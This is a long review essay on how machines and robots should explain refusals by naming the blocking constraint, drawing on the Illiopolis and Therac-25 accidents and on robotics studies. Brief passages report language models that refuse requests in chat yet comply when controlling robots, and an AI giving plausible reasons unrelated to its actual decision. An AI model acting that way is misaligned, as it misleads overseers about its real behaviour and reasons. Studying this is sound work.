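# Explaining a machine's refusal to act by naming the specific constraint

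## What it means for a machine to refuse and to say why

Machines sometimes refuse requests. An overloaded lift does not move, a metal press will not close while its guard is open, and a household robot that takes spoken instructions may refuse one as dangerous. Designers have to decide what, if anything, the person should learn about the reason at that moment. One proposal is that the machine should name the specific constraint, meaning the limit, rule or competing priority that blocks the action, and give the current reading if there is one. The problem is older than talking robots, and a 2004 accident at a chemical plant illustrates most of it.

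The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made polyvinyl chloride by reacting vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable, in heated and pressurised vessels. On the night of April 23, 2004, an explosion killed five workers and destroyed much of the plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the likely course of events from physical evidence and interviews with survivors, since the operator involved was among the dead. He had been washing out reactor D306 and went down a floor to drain the water. There he probably walked by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors and was in the middle of a batch. Its bottom valve would not open because a safety interlock held it shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi). Plant staff later put the pressure in D310 at about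 70 psi. The operator likely thought the reactor was full of wash water and may have concluded that the valve was broken. He used an emergency bypass to open it, and the reactor emptied into the building.

The lamps on his control panel showed whether the valves were open or shut, but not why one stayed shut. *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007) stresses that nothing on that floor showed whether a reactor was running. To find out, he would have had to climb the stairs to the level with the gauges. The plant owned radios, but operators did not normally carry them. Until 2002 he could also have asked a group leader, the colleague best placed to explain why the valve stayed shut. Group leaders were working supervisors who knew when a bypass was proper, but Formosa abolished the post when it bought the plant.

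### A ladder of messages

The plant's engineers could have put more on that panel. For reactor D310 the possible messages form a ladder, and each step up adds information:

1. Silence. The valve stays shut.
2. "Cannot comply."
3. "Interlock active."
4. "Reactor D310 is at 70 psi. This valve stays shut above 10 psi."
5. "The valve will open once D310 is below 10 psi. If you are draining wash water, the reactor open for cleaning is D306."

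Silence and "cannot comply" are both bare refusals, which give no reason. Some other refusals only seem to give one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a scheme for classifying the refusals of language models, instructs its annotators to treat "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" exactly like "I cannot fulfill this request", because the opening phrase describes the speaker, not the obstacle. "Interlock active" is a little better. The operator would have learned from it that the valve was shut on purpose and not jammed. He could not have ruled out a faulty interlock, though, and if he was convinced that the tank held water, he might well have assumed that the interlock was faulty.

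The pressure reading would have contradicted his belief about where he was standing, which none of the lower messages could do. D306, the reactor he meant to drain, had its top hatch open, and an open vessel cannot hold 70 psi. The valve's control system already received the pressure signal to work the interlock, so showing him the reading would have required only a display.

The top message is more demanding. It contains a release condition, which is whatever would have to change for the machine to act, and it suggests a safe way to reach the same goal, which makes it a constructive refusal. The release condition alone would not have been enough at Illiopolis. An operator upstairs vented the reactor at the end of every batch, so the pressure in D310 would eventually have dropped, but draining the vessel onto the floor would still have been a mistake. The interlock tested only the pressure,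 not whether the operator was at the right reactor. The suggestion of a safe alternative would have helped him most, but it depends on information about his purpose that the controller did not have.

Designers can also have a robot refuse without naming the constraint. *When Robots Say No* (2025) asked people to rate a robot's replies to a supervisor who wants it to carry a crate above its rated capacity. In the constructive reply, the robot declines to lift the crate and offers to bring a dolly. In another, labeled empathic, it expresses worry that the lift could harm someone. Neither reply includes the crate's weight or the robot's limit. Experiments in this field commonly compare whole styles of refusal, and few vary only whether the robot names the constraint.

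We can only infer how much a better message would have helped at Illiopolis. The Board listed the missing status information among its key findings, but not among the root or contributing causes. It suggested that the "inconvenience" of the stairs may have led the operator to guess. There is also good reason for caution, because the reactors and their panels already carried number labels and he went to the wrong one anyway. Anyone could reach the bypass and use it without leaving a trace. About two months earlier, an operator at the same plant had used it without permission and mistakenly emptied a reactor into a tank meant for finished batches while the reactor was still running. Managers retrained staff and set an April 1 deadline for a new bypass design, but they were still discussing the design when the deadline passed.

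Accidents at Formosa's other plants give further reason for doubt. At Baton Rouge in 2003, an operator opened the wrong reactor although he could have heard its agitator running. At Delaware City in 2005, an operator with the keys to both locks on a valve took them to the wrong reactor and undid both locks there. Operators can hold such mistaken beliefs despite a fair amount of contrary evidence. The Board judged that a site-wide bypass policy, together with physical control of the bypass equipment, would likely have prevented the deaths, and it made no such claim for a gauge. There is still a reasonable case for the pressure reading, since it would have appeared at the valve at the moment of doubt.

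Another view leaves the panel unchanged and relies on the operator to find out why the equipment will not operate. CCPS's *Why can't I open that valve?* (2013), a one-page bulletin on the accident from the chemical industry's process safety centre, instructs workers to stop, find the reason, and take no action until everybody understands it. This is sound advice, but workers have more to find out for themselves when the equipment gives them little information.

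### Refusal, override and workaround

Here, an agent is any machine or program that can decide whether to carry out a physical action someone asks of it. A refusal is the agent declining that action or delaying it until some condition changes. Delay counts as refusal because the person is blocked either way and often cannot tell which has happened. A common example of delay is a machine guard that stays locked until the risk from the machine has ceased, as described in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on interlocking devices.

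A machine refuses when it withholds an action, whatever it says. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's abstention as withholding execution and lists eight grounds for it, from a missing object to an instruction that contradicts itself. Several of these call for a question ("which block?"), and the refusal then lasts only until the question is answered. Robots often act when they should abstain. The best model tested abstained on 39% of 6,069 instructions that called for it, although better prompting raised one model to 93.6%.

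A model's refusal in chat, however well explained, is weak evidence that it will refuse when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), language models refused 73% of requests when a user put them as text and 84% when the text described the task as a robot's. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the control method. The pattern held on real hardware, where six models refused 18% of 612 trials. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests but refused none of their 201 physical trials.

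The grounds for refusing vary. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) restates five tests that the roboticists Briggs and Scheutz proposed a robot should run before accepting a command. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now given its other goals, is obliged to do it by its social role, and can do it without breaking a norm. Failing any test gives the robot a constraint to name, but only some constraints can be stated in numbers. If a crate is too heavy, the robot can give the crate's weight and its arm's maximum load. If a nurse robot stops fetching water for one patient because another is in cardiac arrest, the constraint is a competing priority, and the robot has to explain which patient comes first.

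An override is a permitted way to make a machine act despite its refusal, while a workaround is an unapproved way, such as disabling the safeguard. Both can use the same equipment. At Illiopolis, using the bypass would have been an override if a supervisor had authorised it during an emergency, but the operator used it without asking, which made it a workaround. ISO calls a workaround "defeat", which covers any reasonably foreseeable action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, whether by hand or with readily available objects such as coins and adhesive tape.

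A hard stop is a refusal that the current user cannot override. The term is familiar from hospital software. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a 2024 review, distinguishes hard stops, which prevent a doctor from ordering a scan outside the guidelines, from soft stops, which allow the order once the doctor gives a reason, and from passive alerts, which the doctor only has to acknowledge. Whether a stop is hard depends on the user, because a supervisor may be able to override a refusal that an operator cannot.

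Slavkovik and colleagues propose letting a user overrule a robot that refuses for the user's own safety, or because an action is illegal or unethical, provided the user accepts liability. They would allow no override when the danger is to the surroundings, including other people nearby, because bystanders have not consented to the risk. If the robot refuses in order to prevent damage to itself or a loss of efficiency, they would permit an override only in an emergency. The rule about bystanders is appealing, but it fits the Illiopolis valve poorly. The plant had a bypass because its emergency procedure for an overheating reactor required operators to open that same valve under pressure and connect the vessel to an empty one. An absolute hard stop would have made that procedure impossible.

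### Alarms, interlocks and agents

An alarm alerts a person and leaves the response to them, while an interlock blocks the machine itself. ISO defines an interlock's purpose as preventing hazardous machine functions under specified conditions. Plants often use the two together. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) investigated a 2018 ethylene release from a reactor at the Kuraray plant in Pasadena, Texas, that had both. One alarm was set to sound at 620 psi. At 640 psi, a second alarm was set to sound and an interlock was supposed to cut off the feed and turn on full cooling. On the day of the accident, both alarms worked and an operator acknowledged them, but the interlock did nothing because staff had disabled it while tracing a different fault. The pressure kept rising until the emergency relief valve opened and sent flammable vapour towards an area where people were working.

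Alarms depend on someone having attention to spare. Before a fire that killed two workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, operators faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that the flood of alarms led to delays and errors. According to Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board's call for 'preventive safeguards'*, the Board argued that an interlock on the feed valve would have stopped the overflow automatically. Research on alarms and clinical alerts therefore applies only partly to refusal messages, because a process keeps running when someone ignores an alarm, whereas the valve stays shut even if someone ignores the message explaining the refusal.

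An agent with language can block an action and also answer a follow-up question, check a claim of authority or suggest the dolly. Slavkovik and colleagues want two channels for this conversation, one in which the agent justifies its refusal and one in which the user authorises the action and accepts liability. But a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. An explanation is faithful when it names what caused the refusal. A display of the valve's pressure would have been faithful as long as the sensor worked, because pressure above 10 psi was what held the valve shut.

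Trust is an attitude, and *When Robots Say No* measures it as one, with a rating from 1 to 7. Compliance and reliance are behaviour. A person complies with a refusal by leaving the action undone, waiting, or going to check. A person relies on an agent by leaving a check to it, for instance by not looking at the gauge because they expect the interlock to catch a mistake. People's behaviour may not match their trust. Someone may rate a robot highly and still reach for the bypass at the end of a long shift, while someone who thinks the robot is useless may comply because the bypass is behind a lock. More trust is not always better, because calibrated trust matches the agent's reliability and is therefore fairly low for an agent that often refuses wrongly.

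### Four positions

Slavkovik and colleagues hold that refusal is meaningless without considered reasons. In the most specific version of that view, the agent should name the exact constraint, with its value and limit, so that the person can check it, fix it or notice their own mistake. A second camp wants the agent to state the danger and offer a safe alternative, and argues that most people want the crate moved and have little use for the load rating. Others would say less, because detail can help someone get round a safeguard and because frequent messages contribute to alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts that are excessive or irrelevant. A fourth position is to change the constraint instead of the message, since people bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work. The ISO standard devotes a chapter to designing machines so that users have less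 motive to defeat the safeguards.

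## The case for naming the exact constraint

People seldom give each other complete instructions, and they often discover what they left out or took for granted only when the other person objects. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues base their case for informative refusals on this. In their view, two parties usually start to find and repair a misunderstanding when one of them refuses. If so, the person who made the request needs the reason, because without it they know that something is wrong with the request but not which part to change.

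Briggs and colleagues take their example from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium and later find it circling the deposit. The area is full of caustic vapours, and the robot is stuck between its order and its rule against damaging itself. When they question it, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan. Briggs and colleagues rewrite the scene twice. In one version, the robot reports that the vapours could damage it, the engineer replies that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes ahead. In the other, the robot reports before leaving that the charts show volcanic activity in that sector, and the engineer sends it to a different deposit. In both versions, the engineer responds to the robot's reason by supplying a fact the robot lacked.

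A bare refusal does less harm if the person can ask a follow-up question. In the second rewrite, the robot at first says only that it will not be able to do the job, so the engineer has to ask why, which takes one more exchange. The operator at Illiopolis had nobody to ask. These dialogues are invented, and Briggs and colleagues describe the benefit as "not hard to imagine" but did not measure it.

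### Five conditions and the replies they lead to

Briggs and Scheutz (2015) turned the idea into a procedure in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*. A command must meet five conditions: knowledge, capacity, priority and timing, social role, and permissibility. Each failed condition calls for a different reply because it leaves the person with something different to do next.

If the robot has no script or plan for the task, it replies that it does not know how to do it. The person can then teach it or ask someone else. Briggs and Scheutz think such a robot should also work out whether it could learn the task, from whom, and how long learning it would take.

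An agent explaining a refusal has to get the kind of constraint right as well as the detail. Capacity involves two questions, whether the robot can physically do the task now and whether it normally can. A robot with a jammed gripper and a robot with no gripper both fail, but only the jammed one is worth repairing. Knowledge and capacity are also easy to confuse. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a robot without legs that was asked to do a squat and replied that it did not know how. After a person taught it the steps (raise your arms, crouch, stand up, lower your arms) and asked again, the robot went through them, found one it could not perform, and replied that it did not know how to crouch down. This reply was specific but misleading, because the obstacle was physical and someone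 who believed the reply would start teaching the robot to crouch. Had the robot's knowledge base recorded the incapacity, the robot would have replied that it could not crouch.

When a robot refuses a request because of priority or timing, it is useful for the robot to name the competing task. The patient who asked the nurse robot for water can then wait or call someone else, and if the robot has ranked the two tasks wrongly, a nurse who hears the reason can correct the ranking.

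Role failures are about who is asking. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, a supervisor can set the robot ordinary goals, but some goals are reserved for an administrator. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot to come to their room when its job is to stay in the common area. The task itself is fine, so the robot should say who could authorise it. One of the robots that Scheutz and colleagues demonstrate does this well. When a person asks it for a mug, it refuses and gives both the constraint, that the mug belongs to Ravenna, and the release condition, that it needs Ravenna's permission.

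Permissibility covers actions that would break a norm, such as harming someone or taking a plank from a neighbour's fence to use as a floorboard. Scheutz and colleagues show a robot with its arms raised, holding a knife, that refuses to let go because "releasing it is unsafe". The rule behind this refusal is more informative than the reply, because it applies when the robot's arms are up, it is holding a knife and a human is in front of it. Lowering the robot's arms or stepping aside would therefore have removed the problem. The robot omits these details to be brief and could supply them if asked. That is reasonable in conversation, but it leaves out the information the person could have acted on.

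Unlike naming a weight limit, naming a norm also passes judgement on the person who asked. In an experiment by Briggs and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of a robot responding to improper requests, either for a hint in a board game or to check an absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and liked the robot less after it. They found the question, if anything, too mild for the wallet. Both replies drew attention to the norm, so the experiment is evidence about tone, not about whether the robot should have mentioned the norm at all.

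In Briggs and Scheutz's best-known demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot near the edge of a desk to walk forward. The robot's sonar finds nothing to stand on, and it declines because "there is no support ahead". The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person promises to catch it, the robot agrees, and at the next command it walks. The promise addresses the missing support. If the robot had said only that walking was unsafe, the person would have had to guess what reassurance it needed, although in this case they could see the edge for themselves. Briggs and Scheutz call the demonstration a proof of concept, and they wrote the function that looks up the relevant facts by hand for these cases.

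When a later robot is told to walk backward, it replies that it cannot because it has no rear sensors. The person assures it that the area is safe, but it refuses again because it does not trust that person. Under its rules, the robot could meet the safety condition either by having rear sensors or by learning from a trusted source that the area was clear. The first reply mentioned only the sensors. Scheutz and colleagues defend such short replies, arguing that listing everything would confuse people. They also expect people to lose trust in a robot that cannot pinpoint its reasons. In this case, though, the person learned about the need for a trusted source only after a second refusal.

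### How an agent finds the constraint

The interlock at Illiopolis had one rule, so finding the constraint was trivial. Finding it is harder when a robot follows a dozen instructions, because each may be harmless alone and the problem may come from a combination of them.

One line of robotics research uses formal logic to turn the user's instructions into a specification, a precise list of what the robot must do and avoid, together with assumptions about its surroundings. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Software then tries to build a controller that provably meets the specification. If none exists, the robot should refuse before it starts, and the user will want to know which instructions caused the refusal.

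Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, distinguish two ways a specification can fail. A specification is satisfiable if the robot can meet every requirement in at least one course of events. It is realizable if the robot can meet them whatever its surroundings do, within the stated assumptions. An order to patrol two rooms with no route between them is unsatisfiable. If there is a route but someone might close a door on it, the order is satisfiable but unrealizable. The instructions "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" are also satisfiable but unrealizable together, because the person might walk into the kitchen. The robot should say that it cannot do an unsatisfiable task, but if the task is only unrealizable, it should say that it cannot guarantee success and name the event that would stop it.

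In either case, the goal is to find a minimal conflict set, which Raman and Kress-Gazit call a minimal unsynthesizable core. A set of requirements on the robot is a minimal conflict set if no controller can meet all of them under the assumptions about the surroundings, but removing any one requirement leaves a set that some controller can meet. Suppose a robot must reach the far end of a building, must not enter room 5 while it senses a person, and must keep its camera on. The only route runs through room 5, so a person who never leaves can block the robot forever. An earlier analysis tool would have highlighted the camera rule along with the other safety rules, but a minimal conflict set leaves it out because it plays no part in the conflict.

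The simplest search drops requirements one at a time and tests again:

1. Start with all the requirements, which together are impossible.
2. Remove one and check whether the robot could now succeed.
3. If the task is still impossible, discard that requirement for good, because the others are enough to cause the failure.
4. If the task becomes possible, put the requirement back.
5. Go on to the next requirement until each has had its turn.

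A single pass is enough because removing a requirement never makes a task harder. If dropping the deadline made the task possible when many other requirements were in force, dropping it will also make the task possible when fewer are.

Finding the exact constraint this way takes one full check per requirement, and the checks can require a lot of computation. Raman and Kress-Gazit report that the worst-case computation for a check is proportional to the cube of the number of possible states. Every additional yes-or-no fact about the robot or its surroundings doubles the number of states, which multiplies that bound by eight. They therefore prefer a quicker method where it works, in which a standard logic solver examines a fixed number of time steps and returns a contradictory subset of the requirements. Most solver calls in their examples took under a millisecond. However, this method can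 give the wrong reason if it covers too few steps. In one example, a robot cannot get from the kitchen to room 3 because a hallway is off limits. If the solver examines only three steps, it returns the floor plan as the reason, since the robot could not cover the distance in three steps even with the hallway open. That explanation is correct for three steps, but it doesn't help the person who banned the hallway.

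The software still has to explain the conflict set to the user in ordinary language. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes software that records how each English sentence was translated into logic, so that it can trace a conflict back to the user's own words. In the paper's hospital example, the user tells a robot to start in the central hall, avoid the lounge, keep its camera on at all times, and never use the camera in restricted areas, which include the hall. Most people would notice the conflict over the camera but might not see why the software also lists the ban on the lounge. The lounge is unrestricted, and the robot could have moved straight into it while switching the camera on, so the ban removes the last way to satisfy the other instructions. A user who learns this can resolve the conflict in four ways, including starting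 the robot in a closet where the camera is allowed.

Lignos and colleagues also had 14 people command a simulated search-and-rescue robot, and the software understood 526 of 559 usable commands. When it failed, its replies were often specific enough to help. One user typed "If there is a bomb, defuse it" and was told that the software did not understand "it". Others were told that the robot did not know how to walk, so they tried "go", which worked. These results are encouraging, but no comparison group received bare refusals, and the study tested how well the software understood commands, not how well it explained conflicting requirements.

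### A crate with two conflicts

Suppose that at 14:00 someone asks a robot to take a 60 kg crate to bay 4 by 14:05. The robot's load limit is 50 kg. The only door to the bay is shut from 13:55 to 14:10, and the trip takes one minute each way. The robot must also sound a beeper while it moves. Treat the delivery itself as fixed and run the search on everything else, where dropping the load limit means pretending that the robot may lift 60 kg:

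| Requirement dropped | Requirements still in force | Can the robot deliver? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the beeper | One piece, load limit, deadline, shut door | No | Discard |
| Keep the crate in one piece | Load limit, deadline, shut door | No | Discard |
| Lift no more than 50 kg | Deadline, shut door | No | Discard |
| Finish by 14:05 | Shut door | Yes, after 14:10 | Keep |
| Leave the door shut until 14:10 | Deadline | Yes, at 14:01 | Keep |

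The search returns the deadline and the door. This is a valid minimal conflict set, and a robot that reports it has named an exact constraint with exact times. The user moves the deadline to 14:20 and gets a second refusal, because the crate is 10 kg too heavy. The search had discarded the weight problem because the door conflict was enough to make the task impossible. If the robot had tested the door and the deadline before the other two constraints, the search would have discarded them and returned the weight conflict instead. Raman and Kress-Gazit note that the answer depends on the order of testing, and a user can't know which order the robot used.

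To find the other conflict, the robot can leave out one requirement from the set it has found and search again. Two searches are enough here because the two conflicts share no requirement. Larger specifications may have many overlapping conflicts, and finding all of them takes many more checks. A robot that stops after finding one conflict should say that there may be others.

A user who wants the crate delivered has to change something in each conflict:

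| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Move the deadline to 14:20 | Refusal: the crate exceeds the load limit |
| Split the crate into two 30 kg loads | Refusal: the door opens after the deadline |
| Split the crate and move the deadline to 14:12 | Refusal: the last load would arrive at 14:13 |
| Split the crate and move the deadline to 14:13 or later | Delivery by 14:13 |
| Split the crate and open the door now | Delivery by 14:03 |
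| Use a robot rated for 60 kg and move the deadline to 14:11 or later | Delivery by 14:11 |

The 14:12 deadline shows a further problem. Removing the deadline would resolve the door conflict, but moving it creates a new requirement that can conflict with the other repair, splitting the crate. Splitting the crate means two trips, so a deadline late enough for one trip is too early. The robot should therefore test both changes together before suggesting them. It might then reply: "The crate weighs 60 kg and I can lift 50. The door is also shut until 14:10. If you split the crate into two loads, I can have both there by 14:13."

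That reply is about as long as a spoken refusal should be. It doesn't suggest opening the door, because the door may be shut for a good reason and the person asking may have no authority over it. It also doesn't suggest raising the load limit. Deciding which constraints the robot should name is separate from deciding which ones a user should be able to change.

### When the refusal is a delay

If the crate weighed 40 kg, the robot would have only the door to explain. "The door is shut" names the constraint correctly, but the person also needs to know when it will open to decide whether to wait, do something else or find another way. If the robot adds that the door opens at 14:10 and the crate can arrive at 14:11, the person can compare that with their own deadline, which may be flexible. When an action is only delayed, it usually helps more to explain what will end the delay and when than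 to describe the obstacle precisely.

Some release conditions are met only if someone acts. The door will open at 14:10 regardless, but Ravenna will give permission only if somebody asks. A person who sees only a robot standing still may wait indefinitely. A robot stopped by a fault can look exactly the same.

Often the agent can't give a reliable time. A robot waiting for people to clear a corridor can name that condition and say that it doesn't know how long the wait will be. This is better than inventing an estimate, since a person who plans around 14:10 and is still waiting at 14:25 has reason to ignore the next estimate or bypass the robot. If the agent gives a time that later changes, it should correct the estimate.

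A constraint can also delay a robot by forcing a detour. Lignos and colleagues describe a robot that must get to the kitchen without entering the dining room, so it takes a longer route through the study. If the user asks what it is doing, it replies that it is trying to visit the kitchen. They suggest that such answers help maintain trust on complicated tasks. But someone who asks during the detour may well know the destination already and be puzzled by the route, and the reply doesn't mention the rule about the dining room that explains it.

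### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed several patients in the 1980s. When it detected a serious error, it suspended treatment and required a full reset. When the error was supposedly minor, it paused, and the operator could resume by pressing "P", up to five times before a reset was required. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the main investigation of the accidents, reports that some of the messages accompanying these stops consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

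*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator started a patient's treatment and the machine paused with "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The operator was used to such interruptions and pressed "P" to resume treatment. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam fired again. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months later. On April 11, the same operator saw the same code while treating another man, who died three weeks later.

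The operator's experience with the machine helps explain her response. She testified that it often stopped, for more reasons than she could remember, and that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and operators could not easily pick out the few that did because the messages were identified only by number.

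The machine displayed the dose, but the reading was wrong. The console showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, which made the problem look like a harmless underdose. The radiation had probably overwhelmed the sensors that measured it, and the software had no warning for that condition. The Illiopolis panel should have included the pressure reading in its refusal, but including the dose reading in this machine's refusal would have encouraged the operator to continue.

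A technician for the manufacturer later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. If the screen had displayed even that, the operator would have had a reason to check on the patient before pressing "P". The message would have come too late to prevent the first burst of radiation, but it might have prevented the second. It might also have helped the people who examined the machine afterwards. The manufacturer's engineers spent a day examining it but couldn't reproduce the code, and the centre put it back into service four days before the second accident.

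Unexplained stops also hid the defect in an older model, the Therac-20, which shared the software error but had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off. Ever since the University of Chicago acquired its machine, fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there connected the blown fuses with the way students edited their entries, but only after news of the Tyler accidents. The hardware protected patients, but because it didn't show why it had stopped the machine, nobody recognized the fault that was killing people on the newer model.

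### An exact constraint may mean nothing to the user

"Dose input 2" may have been precise enough for an engineer, but the obvious objection to naming constraints is that most people who deal with a robot do not know how it works. The message "localization mismatch with odometry" names the constraint exactly, but it helps hardly anyone understand that the robot's estimate of where it is disagrees with its measurement of how far it has moved.

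In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which explanations help non-experts when a robot fails. Participants watched a simulated robot fail while moving household items from a dining table to a kitchen counter, then tried to identify the problem and a solution. One group got no explanation. A second was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. A third was also told the cause in everyday terms, for example that the object was hidden from view. Two more groups got the same explanations as the second and third, plus the last step the robot had completed. People did best with the cause and the last step combined. Das and colleagues conclude that to help a robot, non-experts need to know why it cannot do something as well as what it cannot do.

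This study is closer to a direct test of naming the constraint than most of the research, since the shorter and longer messages differ by little more than a clause giving the cause. But its robots had tried and failed to act, rather than refused. Das and colleagues also chose faults that an ordinary person could understand, such as an object out of reach, and they accept that users won't be able to fix some hardware faults however well the robot explains them. For those faults, it may be most helpful for the robot to name the person who can fix them.

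The objection therefore applies more to technical vocabulary than to specific reasons. People need no training to understand "The crate weighs 60 kg and I can lift 50". Other constraints need more translation, and a good translation keeps the part the user can act on. A message about an occluded object becomes "something is in front of the milk", so the person knows what to move.

### What standards and laws require

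The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 20, 2027, includes a similar requirement for machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The requirement covers a refusal only if a decision to wait or stay still counts as a planned action. It does not include giving the value and limit of a constraint, and it would not apply to a simple interlock with one fixed rule, like the one at Illiopolis.

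IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to the conversation that Briggs and colleagues have in mind. It sets levels of transparency for different groups of people, and developers or buyers decide which level a system should reach. The lowest level for users requires only documentation. At a higher level, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. A robot could meet that level by answering "for safety reasons", since the standard leaves open how specific the answer must be.

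## The case for stating the danger and offering an alternative

If the robot tells the supervisor with the overloaded crate, "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly," the supervisor has a reason to stop and another way to move the crate. Citing the clause of the safety standard behind the robot's load limit would be more exact but less useful, because on this view a person facing a refusal mainly needs to know what could go wrong and what to do instead.

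People can't tell from a limit alone what happens when a machine exceeds it. A robot that lifts too much might wear out a motor slightly sooner, or it might drop the crate on someone's foot. With only the pressure reading, the operator at Illiopolis would have had to work out the consequences himself. The warning "Opening this valve will release flammable vapour into this room" would have stated them. However, he would have had to take that warning on trust, although he could have checked the reading against the gauge upstairs.

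### Warnings in a driving simulator

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. Drivers who heard about the obstacle, with or without the braking message, rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability.

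Drivers who heard both pieces of information had the most negative feelings but drove best, running off the edge of the road 1.06 times on average. Those who heard only that the car was braking ran off it 2.81 times. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car. "Obstacle ahead" by itself made no difference compared with silence. These results need some caution because only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, showed a significant effect.

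The experiment supports giving a reason along with the car's action, but it can't show whether that reason should be the danger or the constraint, because an obstacle in the road is both. The two differ for the crate, where the constraint is a number and the danger is what might happen if the robot violates it.

### Refusals and face

The argument for softer refusals draws on the politeness theory of linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. A person's "face" is the public self-image they want to protect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. The robot's refusal to carry the crate threatens both, because it implies that the supervisor asked for something foolish and also holds up the work. Describing the danger attributes the problem to the crate rather than to the supervisor's judgement, and offering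 a dolly lets the work continue. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* points out that suggestions and offers also impose on the other person's freedom. A supervisor may hear "I can bring a dolly" as an instruction.

The experiment with the board-game hint and the wallet tested how much face threat a refusal should carry. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) first reported it in *Tact in Noncompliance*, and Briggs and colleagues later summarised it. The researchers predicted that a harsher reply would suit a worse request. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

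| Request | Mild reply: "Are you sure that you should be asking me...?" | Harsh reply: "You shouldn't ask me... It's wrong!" |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the game (mild violation) | Harshness about right, no clear drop in liking | Too harsh, clear drop in liking |
| Look in another player's wallet (severe violation) | Not harsh enough, no clear drop in liking | Harshness about right, no clear drop in liking |

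The harshness ratings fit the prediction, although the evidence that the mild reply was too mild for the wallet request was weaker. The likeability ratings fit less well. If people liked the robot more when its reply matched the request, both mismatches should have lowered its ratings, but only the harsh reply to the hint request clearly did. The statistical comparison in Jackson and colleagues also slightly favours (by a factor of about 1.5) a model in which request and reply affect liking separately over one in which the match also matters. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot unsure how serious a request is may do better to err on the mild side, at least if the goal is to be liked.

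This is limited support for constructive refusal, because neither reply offered the player an alternative. The participants also only watched the robot rebuke somebody else, and people might react more strongly when their own face is at stake.

Tuning a robot's tone to please people carries risks as well. In a follow-up with 118 participants, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it issued strong rejections, but liked a female-presenting robot less. A designer who followed those ratings would build the bias into the product. Human manners may also be the wrong model, since Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found that people expect robots to adjust their politeness but don't expect them to copy human politeness strictly.

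Kind wording can also insult the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a chat model refuses to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then encourages the user to see a mental health professional if they are having thoughts of harming others. The paper classifies this suggestion as empathy, but it also implies that the user may be ill. Across the 16 models studied, 70% of refusals gave a moral reason, 55% offered an alternative or changed the topic, and 39% provided some substitute help. The models therefore often combine an alternative with a judgement on the user. The study did not measure how users react to this combination.

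### How much people trust the robot with the dolly

The dolly reply comes from a survey in *When Robots Say No*, which introduces a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. The 54 participants, mostly young adults in Ukraine, read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. For each scenario, they saw one of three responses at random. On average, they rated their trust at 2.84 out of 7 for robots that obeyed, 6.11 for robots that refused with an expression of concern, and 6.20 for robots that refused and offered an alternative. They also judged refusals that offered an alternative to be the safest response.

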